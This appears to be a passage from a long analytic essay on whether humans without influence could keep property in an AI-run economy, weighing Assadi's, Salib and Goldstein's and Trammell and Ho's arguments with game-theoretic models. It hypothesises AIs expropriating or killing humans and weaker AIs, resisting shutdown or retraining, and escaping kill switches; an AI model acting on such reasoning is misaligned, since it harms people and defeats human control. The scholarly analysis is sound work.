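In his 1997 article *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast studied when one group will object to the robbery of another. In his model, a ruler governs two groups and needs the support of at least one. He can violate one group's rights and stay in power if the other keeps supporting him, but he loses power if both resist.

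An invented example shows why the ruler may succeed. Suppose each group has 10, the ruler tries to take 3 from group A, and resisting costs a group 1. Group A ends up with 7 if it gives in and 6 if it resists alone. Group B has 10 if it stands aside and 9 if it helps group A resist. If this happens only once, group B stands aside and the ruler takes the 3. If it may happen again, group B has a reason to help if doing so lowers its own chance of losing 3 later by more than a third. The ruler can raise that threshold to two thirds by giving group B 1 of the takings for its support, because group B would then lose 2 by helping group A.

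Weingast's repeated game can settle into a pattern in which both groups always resist the ruler together, or one in which the ruler robs group A forever with group B's support. He uses England in the 1680s as an example of a change from the second pattern to the first. The Tories supported the Crown while it attacked the Whigs' rights, but when James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties combined against him. Afterwards they wrote down which acts by a king would count as violations, which made it easier for both to resist together.

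In this model, group A has something to offer group B, because group B will need its help one day. An owner with no power couldn't help in return, so group B would protect her only if it expected that letting her be robbed would make group B more likely to be robbed too.

### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi builds his argument on that expectation in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property. He argues that AIs with savings would not want to undermine the system that protects them. An AI that joined in robbing humans would have to wonder whether it might be robbed next. Even if nobody took its property, there would be less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

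Assadi doesn't assume that humans would still be useful. On Daniel Filan's podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers, he said that humans could live entirely on rents and dividends (AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). The human owners in his argument don't work, don't control any officials, and would lose a war, so the argument directly challenges premise 4.

Assadi's main example is Alaska. He puts the state's wealth at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that affection for fellow Americans partly explains why they don't, but thinks the biggest reason is that everyone else would then doubt the safety of their own property.

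The example shows that the stronger side doesn't always take what it could. But Alaskans have power of their own. They produce oil and fish that other Americans buy. They elect two senators, and the Constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Filan added that Alaskans own a lot of guns and would make an invasion difficult, and that he, as a resident of another state, is in much the same position as an Alaskan. None of this would be true of obsolete humans in an economy run by AIs.

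Assadi cites war communism as evidence of what happens when people stop trusting that their property is secure. Under this policy, which ran in Russia from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, seized food from peasants and tried to abolish private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%.

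*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) reports that Russian industrial production eventually settled at around 25% of its prewar level. Output per head fell by a fifth between 1913 and 1917, then halved in the next two years. In 1921, the year of the famine, there was less than half as much food per person as before the war.

It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the attack on property. Russia had lost Ukraine, which had provided two fifths of the 1913 grain harvest. It was fighting a civil war, prices were rising by more than 20% a month, and the weather in 1921 was terrible. Even so, some of the timing supports Assadi. Harrison and Markevich point out that output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting, and that half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918. The decline was concentrated in the sectors that the Bolsheviks nationalised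 early. Between 1917 and 1919 peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting, but also by 12% in provinces without any. Markevich and Harrison's earlier *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011) found that the economy did better in the First World War than historians had thought and correspondingly worse in the civil war, so more of the collapse came after the Bolsheviks took power.

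A bigger problem for Assadi's use of the case is that the Bolsheviks robbed people who were producing things. They took grain from the peasants who grew it and factories from the people who ran them. The landlords lost their estates too, but mostly to peasant communities, and farming carried on at a low level. War communism is good evidence that an economy suffers when the state takes what people produce, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if a society took property only from people who produced nothing. After 1945, under American occupation, Japan forced most of its landlords to sell their land at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. Their tenants became owners, and the economy went on to grow very fast.

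### Cutting out the unproductive

Filan made this objection in general terms. Property is useful because it gets people to work and invest. If some AIs do useful work and humans do none, the AIs could stop honoring the property claims of everyone who contributes nothing. Because that dividing line is obvious, any AI that still contributes would have no reason to think it was next.

Assadi replied that working AIs will not be useful forever. He imagined humans alongside three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in rising order of ability. The A systems are useful today and are saving their wages, but newer systems will eventually make them obsolete too, leaving them in the same position as the humans. He argued that a rule that the useless lose their property, such as "He who does not work, neither shall he eat", is bad for anyone who expects to become useless. An AI that wanted to retire and enjoy its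 savings would have the same reason to oppose such a rule, though he didn't want his case to depend on AIs wanting to retire.

This is a good answer to Filan as long as new kinds of AI keep arriving, but the reasoning can fail if they stop. Suppose everyone knows that the tenth generation will be the last. It will never become obsolete, so it has nothing to fear from taking the property of the other nine. The ninth can foresee that it will lose its savings whether or not it spares the humans, so it gains nothing by sparing them. The eighth can foresee what the ninth will do, and so on back to the first. The argument works only if each generation thinks it likely enough that another will follow and be influenced by its example.

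Filan suggested that AI progress might one day reach a physical limit. Assadi thought this was far off and that economies would keep changing even then. The best kind of company depends on social conditions as well as engineering, and even changing fashions in children's bracelets could make one kind of AI obsolete and another valuable.

Assadi also had a reply for the case in which some AIs could never become obsolete. Suppose these AIs make up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs make up the other 40%. If the strong AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might fear for their own property and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan answered that the strong AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Conquest might tempt AIs more than humans, because human conquerors can't quickly fill a country with copies of themselves. Assadi responded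 that computers are easier to destroy than land, and that AIs facing robbery could wreck their own machines first. He added that an economy would probably always need some small, cheap models for repetitive tasks, so the strong AIs would have to replace the ones they killed. Whether the threat would work depends on how well owners protect their computers, and neither he nor Filan claimed to know.

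Filan also asked why, on Assadi's reasoning, people don't spare pigs. Humans might worry that future AIs will treat them as they treat weaker animals, but most people still eat meat. Assadi replied that until recently almost nobody had thought about more capable successors, whereas AIs will know from the start that they will have them. He also thought it important that pigs neither understand nor respect anyone's property, while humans and AIs would have grown up in the same legal system. He compared humans to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon doesn't take the man's stall, even though he couldn't explain Amazon's corporate structure.

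The ice cream seller is a better example than Alaska of an owner with little political influence. But courts protect him as they protect everyone, and Amazon could not rob him without breaking laws that also protect Amazon. His case shows how safe a weak owner can be when a strong company still needs the courts, but not whether the company would spare him if it no longer needed them.

### What observers would learn from a robbery

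Fear of being robbed next also depends on how others describe the victims. If AIs robbed humans, an observer could conclude that owners are no longer safe, that unproductive owners are no longer safe, or just that humans are no longer safe. Assadi's reply to Filan works for the second conclusion, since any AI may become unproductive, but not for the third, since no AI will become human.

*The case for AI property rights* considers a system in which only AIs have property. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world that way when they could form many other coalitions, some including humans. He thinks they would be much more likely to do so if humans denied AIs all rights, because every AI would then have the same grievance. This makes his proposal more attractive, but human owners would still be relying on AIs not to notice, or not to care about, a difference between AIs and humans that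 would be obvious to every AI. In Weingast's terms, the humans would be group A, with nothing to offer group B.

How much humans own also affects how secure their property is. Suppose humans own a fraction h of the world's property, and AIs strong enough to take it own the rest. If the AIs leave humans alone, they safely keep 1 − h. If they take everything, they have 1, but with probability p a later generation takes it from them, which leaves them with 1 − p on average. Restraint is the better choice only if p is greater than h. If humans own 10%, a p above 10% is enough to protect them, but if they own 99%, p has to be above 99%.

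Robbery might also shrink the economy. If it destroyed half of all wealth, AIs that owned 90% would lose by taking the other 10% from humans, because they would be left with at most 50% of the original total. But AIs that owned 1% could increase their wealth up to fiftyfold by taking the other 99%, so they would gain unless they were almost certain to lose it again. These figures ignore the risk of losing the fight and treat the AIs as a single owner, although robbers often fight over what they take. Still, fear of being robbed next protects a small holding much better than a large one. Assadi expects humans to have a small holding, because AIs would earn higher wages, invest them and eventually own most property whatever humans do, while in Christiano's scenario humans start with 99%.

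Assadi's argument is also about total expropriation, in which humans lose everything and perhaps their lives. His account of American policy towards Indian tribes shows that partial expropriation is different. He criticises Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees, which broke treaties, as a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it taught tribes further west not to trust the government. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was to teach tribes modern farming, after which, by Assadi's rough estimate, they would need only a tenth of their land and the government could get the rest. Assadi described this to Filan as a partly coerced sale and thought it economically rational, though he did not call it just. A group treated this way might survive, and even live better than before, but it would not have kept its share.

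Mistakes could also start a collapse that nobody wanted. Filan suggested that even if robbing humans was never rational, it might look slightly attractive, and each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying it. With 100 such AIs acting independently, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one tried. After the first robbery, the others would have less reason to hold back, since the trust they were protecting would already be damaged. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. That would help human owners, but they would depend on police they couldn't influence.

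He excludes the case where a single AI, or a well-coordinated group of them, quickly becomes so capable that it needs nobody else, because it would then have no reason to preserve trust in property. In the essay he gives a 5–10% chance to the kind of rapid self-improvement that could lead to this. He told Filan that he would put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without those rights. He offered these figures as personal guesses.

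### Peace through trade

The lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want to give AIs property rights, but they expect a different mechanism to keep humans safe. On an earlier episode of Filan's podcast, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib said that how AIs treat humans will depend partly on how humans treat them, and that legal status is a large part of that treatment. Salib and Goldstein's paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argues that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. AI companies own their systems and have every reason to shut down or retrain one whose goals differ from theirs, and the system has good reason to resist.

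Salib and Goldstein propose solving this with many small contracts rather than a peace treaty. No court could enforce a treaty, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue. A court can enforce a small contract, such as one in which humans supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and both sides gain from it. After enough such contracts, each side would lose more in future trade by attacking than it could gain from victory. AIs would need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed them.

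They are much less optimistic about simply giving AIs a right not to be shut down. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only by making humans worse off. Human owners who produced nothing would be in a similar position, because AIs would have to give something up to respect their property and would get no direct benefit from doing so.

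So it matters a lot whether humans would still have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, for longer than most people expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to prove 100 theorems or repair 10 machines, while a person can prove one theorem or repair one machine in that time. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 theorems for each machine it repairs, while the person gives up only one. If the AI mainly wants theorems, both gain when it pays the person more than the value of one theorem and less than the value of 10 for each repair.

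This works only while computing is scarce and keeping a person alive uses little that the AI needs. If the land and energy that supported the person for an hour could power another hour of computing, the AI would get 10 repairs from them instead of one. Horses still had a comparative advantage at some jobs after tractors arrived, but their work often wasn't worth the cost of their feed.

Human owners could survive the end of human work under Assadi's argument, but might not under Salib and Goldstein's, which relies on trade. But the trade argument doesn't depend on what AIs will fear from their successors, since an AI that didn't care about precedent would still not want to kill a supplier it needed.

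### Safe without influence

A productive owner without influence is fairly safe if nobody can get as much by robbing her as by trading with her or taxing her, and if anyone who could rob her expects to be around long enough to collect. An owner who only lives on rents needs more than that. Every party must depend on at least some of the others, and those others must be likely to hear about a robbery and to think it could happen to them, either because they expect to be unproductive owners one day or because they depend on people who do. Her holding must also be small compared with what the robbers would risk by taking it.

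Many rich countries roughly meet these conditions today. A pensioner with shares and a flat can't defend either, but most people who could vote to take them hope to retire with savings themselves. It is much less clear that the conditions would last for centuries, or apply to humans who owned nearly everything.

Premise 4 would become unfalsifiable if its defenders said that these owners have influence because the losses anyone would suffer by robbing them change what other people do. Counting help from powerful friends as influence would have the same effect.

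It is reasonable to call an owner's means of protecting her property influence if she controls it and can also use it for other purposes. Alaskans can use their votes to get a road built as well as to protect their property. A worker who can strike can also demand higher pay, and someone with a rifle can threaten her neighbours. An owner protected only by other people's fear that they would be robbed next has no such influence. She can't withdraw their fear, sell it or use it to obtain a better law. Whether it protects her depends on what those people expect from one another.

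Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that no owner can stay safe for long without influence of her own. She could stay safe through the convention Hume describes or in the way Assadi argues. But she couldn't repair the arrangement if it started to fail. If the other parties began to think of her as a special case, she couldn't vote or strike to change their minds, and by then she might also have nothing left to trade.

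## Can owners pay for their own enforcement?

A rich owner may not need to rely on other people's fear of being robbed next, because she can hire guards, build walls and buy weapons. If protection is for sale like anything else, a group with 99% of the world's money could buy about 99% of the protection and use it to keep its share of resources. Premise 3 of the objection, that a lasting share requires institutions to go on recognising the owner's claim, would then be false, because owners could replace the institutions with their own force.

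An owner who hires guards must pay them, and money is useful to them only if other people accept it. She could avoid that problem by paying them in grain from her own barn, but they must still prefer their wages to seizing the barn. If she hires supervisors to watch the guards, she has the same problem with the supervisors, and with anyone she hires to watch them.

### What loyal guards cost

Suppose an estate worth £10 million yields 5% a year, or £500,000, and its owner hires 20 armed guards. Together the guards could seize the estate, and nobody outside would stop them or refuse to deal with them afterwards. Each would get land worth £500,000, which would bring in £25,000 a year. A guard who cares only about money therefore stays loyal only if the job pays at least £25,000 a year more than he could earn elsewhere. For 20 guards that comes to £500,000, the estate's whole income. Hiring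 ten guards wouldn't save the owner anything, because each guard could then expect twice as much from seizing the estate.

In general, suppose an estate is worth V and yields a fraction r of its value each year, and the guards expect a robbery to bring them a fraction q of that value. They will stay loyal if the owner pays them a total premium of at least

q × r × V

every year. In the example, q is 1. If courts would probably return the estate to her and few people would buy it from thieves, q might be 0.01, and the premium would fall to £5,000 a year. Most people who employ security guards today are in this position. They can hire protection cheaply because somebody else makes stolen property hard to use.

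Roman emperors had no such outside help against their own bodyguards. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. He ruled for about nine weeks, until a general with a larger army marched on Rome and the guards abandoned him.

### Where the regress can stop

An owner can defend her property herself without paying anyone, so personal force ends the regress. But the force she can use herself doesn't grow with her wealth, because she can guard only one place at a time.

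Some people, such as close relatives or followers who share her cause, would refuse to rob her at any price. She can't simply buy more of this loyalty as her holdings grow, and it may not extend to her heirs. The sultans of medieval Egypt tried to create such loyalty by buying enslaved boys from far away and training them as soldiers called Mamluks, who had no local families and owed their careers to their master. The Mamluks of Sultan al-Salih Ayyub served him until he died in 1249, but within months they had killed his son and taken power.

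Repeated dealing can also deter guards from stealing. A security company with a thousand similar clients would be foolish to rob one of them, because it would lose the other 999. But if one client owns nearly everything, robbing her might bring the company more than all its other business ever could. So this stopping point, too, protects a small holding better than a large one.

Owners could instead pool their money to pay for a common police force, but each would prefer the others to pay. In an experiment in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights* (Bruner and Boyce, 2013), participants competed under anarchy and could contribute towards property rights. They contributed nothing when they had no way to commit in advance. A binding commitment would be one solution, but someone would have to enforce it.

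A machine that obeys its owner has no use for the estate, so the owner need not pay it a premium. This ends the regress only if its makers left no way for anyone else to give it orders, and nobody can steal the owner's credentials or alter the software. If the machine is a capable AI, it must also be aligned, and the failure Christiano takes most seriously is not knowing how to build aligned AI. An unaligned AI guard would be in the same position as the 20 men on the estate, and might have more use for the land than they did.

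Robbers could use obedient machines too. A general today needs soldiers willing to attack, and some may refuse. If machines did the fighting, he could attack without persuading anyone. Each owner's security would then depend on how strong her force was compared with everyone else's.

### Turning money into force

Economists describe such conflicts with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. In a common version, if one side puts in x and the other puts in y, the first side's chance is

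x^m / (x^m + y^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive the conflict is, meaning how much difference a given advantage makes. We can also read the result as the share of the prize that the first side gets. If two sides have 60 and 40 units of resources and commit everything to the fight, the larger side gets 60% at m = 1, 69% at m = 2 and 84% at m = 4.

If the sides then fight again with what they have won, each round raises the ratio between them to the power m.

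| Decisiveness | Larger side's share after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| m = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| m = 2 | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| m = 4 | 84% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The shares persist only at m = 1, and there is no obvious reason why military technology would make m exactly 1. Even then, if the fight is for the whole prize, the larger side keeps 60% only on average, because it has a 60% chance of getting everything and a 40% chance of getting nothing.

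In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer linked m to the balance between attack and defence. On the Western Front in the First World War, trenches and machine guns kept m low, because a larger army couldn't easily turn its advantage into a breakthrough. Tanks and aircraft raised m in the Second World War by letting an attacker concentrate its strength faster than the defender could respond. Hirshleifer found that rivals can go on dividing resources without a government only if additional fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone has enough to live on. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) describes a related result by Stergios Skaperdas, that cooperation is possible if no individual's actions have too large an effect on the chance of winning.

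A group with 99% of the force would have little to fear from decisive weapons, since it would win 99.99% of the time at m = 2. But 99% of the money may not buy 99% of the force. Suppose one unit of the AI's resources produced as much force as 150 units of the humans' resources. The humans' 99 units would then face the equivalent of 150, and the humans would win 40% of the time at m = 1, 30% at m = 2 and 16% at m = 4.

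Rich owners also give up more production when they fight with everything they have. Hirshleifer earlier described a "paradox of power", in which the poorer side often gains on the richer one because it has more to win by fighting and less to lose by not producing. In a simple version of his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, then both fight over their combined output. At m = 1, sides that start with 60 and 40 each do best by putting 25 into fighting. They produce 50 between them and get 25 each, so the richer side loses its whole lead.

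Christiano's 99-to-1 case works out differently, but the humans still lose part of their share. The AI puts its single unit into fighting. If the humans put in F, they win a fraction F/(F + 1) of the output, which is 99 − F, so they expect

F/(F + 1) × (99 − F).

The humans keep the most when F is 9. They then produce 90 and keep 81, and the AI gets the other 9. The AI's share has risen from 1% to 10%, although a unit of fighting effort is equally effective on either side.

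The humans could keep 99% by copying the AI and putting all their resources into fighting, but then nobody would produce anything to share. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule out this outcome, because it assumes that the total is fixed. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that everything the humans produce can be seized. They would lose less if they could keep most of it from being seized.

### When wealth itself is power

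In a contest of this kind, the weaker side always has some chance of winning. *Pillage and Property* (Jordan, 2006) studies the opposite extreme, in which any group can rob a less powerful group with certainty and at no cost. In one version, a group's power is its members' total wealth, which is about as close as a model can come to the idea that holding a share of resources is enough to protect it.

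Jung explains that in this version, a division of wealth is safe from every robbery only if each person has all of the wealth, half of it or none. If someone has a third, the others have two thirds between them and can rob him. If someone has 60%, he can rob everyone else.

Jordan also used a less demanding test, the stable set. This is a collection of divisions in which no robbery leads directly from one to another, while from any division outside the collection, some robbery leads to one inside. When wealth is power, there is exactly one stable set. It contains all the divisions in which each person has either nothing or a share from the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For three people, there are only three patterns, according to *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014): one person has everything, two have half each, or one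 has half and the others have a quarter each.

The last pattern is the least obvious. Suppose Ann has 50, while Bob and Carol have 25 each:

- Ann is strong enough to rob Bob. But she would then have 75 and could rob Carol too. If Carol foresees this and helps Bob, they have 50 between them, and Ann can't rob people who are as strong as she is.
- Ann could offer Bob part of Carol's wealth in return for his help. If both of them gained, Ann would end up with more than 50, and Bob would be her next victim, so he has reason to refuse.
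- Bob and Carol can't rob Ann, because they are no stronger than she is.

This balance would hardly ever last in an economy where people's wealth grows at different rates. If Ann's wealth grew by just 2% while the others' stayed the same, she would have 51 against their 50 and could take everything.

Humans with 99% of the wealth could easily rob an AI with 1% if they acted as one owner. But if they were 99 separate owners with 1% each, the division wouldn't be stable, because 1/100 isn't in the series. Either 64 or 128 equal owners could balance one another. The model gives no reason to expect owners to keep a share of 99%, or of any other size, merely because they began with it.

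The stable divisions depend on how wealth turns into power. In one case Rowat and Kerber consider, each person's power is the square root of her wealth. Someone with two thirds of the total then has exactly as much power as two people with a sixth each combined, so that division is stable and the division into a half and two quarters no longer is. If each person also has enough power that doesn't depend on wealth, the only stable divisions among three people give two of them half each and the third nothing. With another formula for power, no stable set exists.

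Other changes to the model don't make shares much safer. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, allowed people to differ in personal strength and found that, with three people, at most six divisions of wealth were safe from every robbery. Jung placed people in different regions, so a group had to gather in one place before combining its power, but this didn't change which divisions were completely safe.

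Even a trade that would benefit everyone can fail if it changes who has power. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), Jordan considered owners who could give land to people who would use it better. After the transfer, the original owners might be too weak to make the recipients compensate them, so they would block it. India's princes took this risk when they exchanged their states for annual payments.

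### Strength that money can't buy

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) removes the link between wealth and power. In its model, everyone has a fixed rank in strength, and a stronger person can take whatever a weaker one has without giving anything up. In one example, there are as many houses as people, and nobody can use more than one house. The strongest person takes the house she likes best, the next strongest takes his favourite among the rest, and so on. The result is stable because anyone who prefers another house is weaker than the person living in it.

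The allocation is also efficient, since no other allocation would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that economists often praise markets for their efficiency, but a system based purely on force can be efficient too. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't protect an owner. Who owned which house at the start doesn't affect the final allocation, and an owner can't use her wealth to move up the ranking.

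The model leaves out coalitions, so the strongest person never faces several weaker ones together. It also limits how much each person can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without this limit, the strongest would take everything. The weak keep something because the strong reach their limit, but an AI that could always use more material for paperclips would never reach one.

Real owners usually fall somewhere between Jordan's model and this one. Money buys some force, but a billionaire may still not be able to buy an army that her government controls, or a weapon that only a rival knows how to make.

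### Gold miners and oligarchs

Thousands of miners came to California during the gold rush that began in 1848. There was no effective legal authority, so they relied on personal force to protect their claims. The miners in each district agreed on a code that set the size of claims and the rules for keeping them. Umbeck's *The California Gold Rush* (1977) treated exclusivity, the ability to keep others out, as the key to understanding property rights. His *Might Makes Rights* (1981) went further and argued that a code could last only if it gave each miner about as much as he could have taken by force. Since most miners had guns and were about equally dangerous, they divided the land into claims of roughly equal value.

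Karen Clay and Gavin Wright dispute Umbeck's view that the codes made claims secure. In *Order Without Law?*, they describe the gold rush as a race for a small number of very valuable deposits. They found that the codes dealt as much with the rights of claim-jumpers, who took over other miners' claims, as with the rights of holders, and that this led to constant insecurity and lawsuits. In *Gold Rush Legacy*, they report that jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim, because the rules often favoured a newcomer who would put it to use sooner.

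*Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* draws on eyewitness reports and gives a more favourable account. On this account, claims were stable because each miner reasonably expected the others to stand up for their rights. Miners took disputes to arbitrators and accepted their decisions. This comes close to the conventions that last without paid force. It may also be compatible with a lot of claim-jumping, because if a code opened neglected claims to newcomers, a miner could lose his claim without anyone breaking the rules.

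These were small claims that a miner had to keep working. A rich man who wanted a hundred of them would have needed other men to dig and defend them, and those men could have staked claims of their own. On Umbeck's account, personal force allowed people to hold property without a state, but it produced roughly equal shares, whatever wealth the miners had brought.

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters argued in *Oligarchy* (2011) that the very rich always have to defend their wealth, but that their methods vary. Medieval warlords fought for their land themselves, with their own castles and armed followers. Under Suharto in Indonesia, oligarchs depended on a single ruler who protected them but could also ruin them. In democracies, according to Claassen's summary of Winters in *Property and Political Power*, oligarchs no longer protect their property themselves and instead rely on an impersonal,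 bureaucratic state. Winters thinks they now spend their money mainly on lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to protect their incomes from taxation.

These oligarchs could afford many guards, but they leave most enforcement to police and courts. This fits the calculation about the estate, since an owner who can rely on a state pays much less for loyalty. But states also forbid private armies, and some billionaires might keep them if they could, so the oligarchs' reliance on the state is weaker evidence than it seems.

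In France before the Revolution, people could own parts of the enforcement system. According to Claassen, who draws on the historian Rafe Blaufarb, lords had civil and criminal jurisdiction over the people on their land. The Crown, short of money, sold posts in the courts, the bureaucracy and the army. Buyers could resell these posts, include them in a dowry or borrow against them, much as they could with other property.

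In August 1789, during peasant riots, France's National Assembly abolished the lords' courts and the sale of judicial offices. It later compensated office holders, largely in a new paper currency that soon lost most of its value. Owning a judge's post had given a family some control over how the courts treated other people's claims, but the family's claim to the post still depended on the state.

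### From cash payments to kill switches

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider how people could keep an income if machines did nearly all the work. They compare proposals for sharing the proceeds by how much control each would give citizens over the machines and companies that generate them.

| Arrangement | What citizens control | Who else has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
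| Voluntary gifts from the owners of the robots | Nothing | The owners, who must go on giving |
| Universal basic income, a regular cash payment | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | The state and the companies it taxes |
| A sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares for the public | Their votes for a state that is also a shareholder | The state, and whoever enforces shareholders' rights |
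| Universal basic capital, which gives each citizen shares | Their own votes as shareholders, and their dividends | The companies, and whoever enforces shareholders' rights |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Devices that can direct, stop or destroy particular machines | Whoever installs, maintains and could disable the devices |

The last column goes beyond Trammell and Ho's comparison. They point out that a shareholder can receive dividends wherever a company moves, without the state acting as an intermediary. This protects her from a government that stops sending cheques. But a share is still an entry in a register, and an owner can easily lose the use of such an entry, as the Russian central bank did with its securities.

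A kill switch is a more physical kind of control. Trammell and Ho compare it to a strike. Workers have been able to pressure employers and governments by withholding their labour, and people whose labour had lost its value could switch off some of the machines instead. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They include it to show how far direct control could go.

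In the estate calculation, a reliable switch lowers q without a court's help. An owner who can destroy her robot factory from anywhere can leave a thief with nothing. But suppose the factory is worth 100, and the thief offers to let her keep 10 if she leaves it running. She gets nothing if she destroys it, so she may well accept, and a thief who expects this has good reason to take the factory. A switch that only stops the machines may serve her better, because she can use it more than once, just as workers can strike more than once.

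The switch also doesn't give people power in proportion to what they own. If a factory needs ten machines and ten people own one each, any one owner can stop the whole factory and demand more than a tenth of the income. Christiano worries about a small minority threatening to destroy the world, which is an extreme version of the same problem.

Trammell and Ho don't think people necessarily need this much control. Developed countries already make large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, and they see no reason this must stop. If one rich citizen evades his taxes, the others in effect act against him, because their taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. But Trammell and Ho understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy, which a shock or a new bargain could upset.

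People could also use a basic income to buy whatever control they wanted, such as voting shares or a family farm. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a state might provide control directly. People might save too little, for example because they trusted the payments to continue. Spreading control widely might protect even those who hadn't bought any, by making it harder for the richest to dominate everyone else. And the state could probably install kill switches more cheaply, or at least more quickly, than millions of small shareholders could.

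If the state installed the switches, however, owners would depend on it to install ones that worked. They would also need technicians to maintain the switches and a communication network to carry the signal. An armed robber could force an owner to hand over her codes. A government or an AI that wanted the machines could replace the switches during routine maintenance, and most owners wouldn't find out until they tried to use one.

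## Can influence over an institution be held as a share?

Owners who can't replace courts and police with their own guards need those institutions to keep recognising their claims. A group with 99% of the world's wealth might therefore try to acquire 99% of the influence over those institutions and keep it as it keeps its wealth. According to premise 5 of the objection, no group can do this, because no one can keep influence over an institution as a share.

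### What an owner can do with a share

Suppose a woman owns a tenth of the money in a country where banks and courts work normally. She can divide it equally between two children, giving each a twentieth. She keeps it whatever alliances the other owners form. She can lend it, leave it in her will, or spend it without the other owners' agreement. Influence over a legislature, a court or an army is much harder to divide, keep, transfer or use independently.

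| Test | Legislature | Court | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder divide it? | A party can split its seats between two new parties, but both may then be powerless | A government that chose five of nine judges has a majority, but two or three of them can't decide a case alone | A general can split his troops, but an enemy may beat each half |
| Can she keep it whatever others do? | No, because two rivals may combine against her | No, because the legislature may add judges | No, because rivals may combine or soldiers may desert |
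| Can she transfer it? | Rarely, since members can't normally sell or bequeath their seats | No, since judges don't have to obey whoever inherits from the person who chose them | Only if the soldiers accept the new commander |
| Can she use it without the others' consent? | Only if she has a majority | Only if her judges are a majority | Only if the soldiers obey |

Influence over a court can be hard even to measure. Under the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, which six countries signed in Rome in 1957, the governments appointed seven judges by common agreement. Each government could block a candidate, but none could appoint one alone. The judges had to be independent, so a government that got its favourite candidate onto the court wasn't supposed to influence him afterwards.

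The same treaty restricted transfers of votes in the Council, where the governments made decisions. A member could cast a vote for at most one absent colleague, so a rich country couldn't collect the votes of all the others, even if they were willing to hand them over.

### One decision for a whole territory

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". People who aren't officials can also use force, as when a security guard throws out a trespasser, but on Weber's account they have the right to do so only because the state permits it. He thought people may obey out of habit, devotion to a leader or belief in the law, as well as out of fear.

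Someone has to make the final decision in such a territory, and that power is hard to share. Suppose the woman's friends have 60% of the influence over the court that rules on the squatter in her house, and his friends have 40%. The court can't divide an eviction in those proportions. It could give her six of the ten rooms, but that would also be a single order, and either side might hate it. If each side had its own police force and enforced its own preferred answer, the two forces would fight, and the territory would have no state in Weber's sense.

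If the woman's friends are a majority of the judges and vote together every time, they will win every case. With 60 percent of the judges, for example, they would win 100 cases out of 100 rather than 60, so the results don't become proportional over many cases.

Power over enforcement used to be easier to hold as a share. Weber writes that a feudal vassal paid for the courts and administration of his district out of his own pocket and brought his own equipment to war. He could use these without asking the other vassals, and his lord had to share power with him, so his position was quite close to owning a share. But Weber thought the modern state began when princes, helped by staff with no independent power, took these means away from the people who held them in their own right. By his time, no official personally owned the money he paid out or the weapons he controlled. If premise 5 means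 that nobody has ever held enforcement as a share, the vassals are a counterexample, but they also lost that share to the princes above them.

### Luxembourg's vote

A modern country can have a definite number of votes in an institution, which looks more like a share. In the European Economic Community's Council, which began work in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. When the treaty called for a qualified majority, a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, usually needed 12 of the 17 votes.

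Luxembourg seemed to have done very well. Germany had about two hundred times as many people but only four times as many votes. Luxembourg paid 0.2% of the Community's general budget, compared with Germany's 28%.

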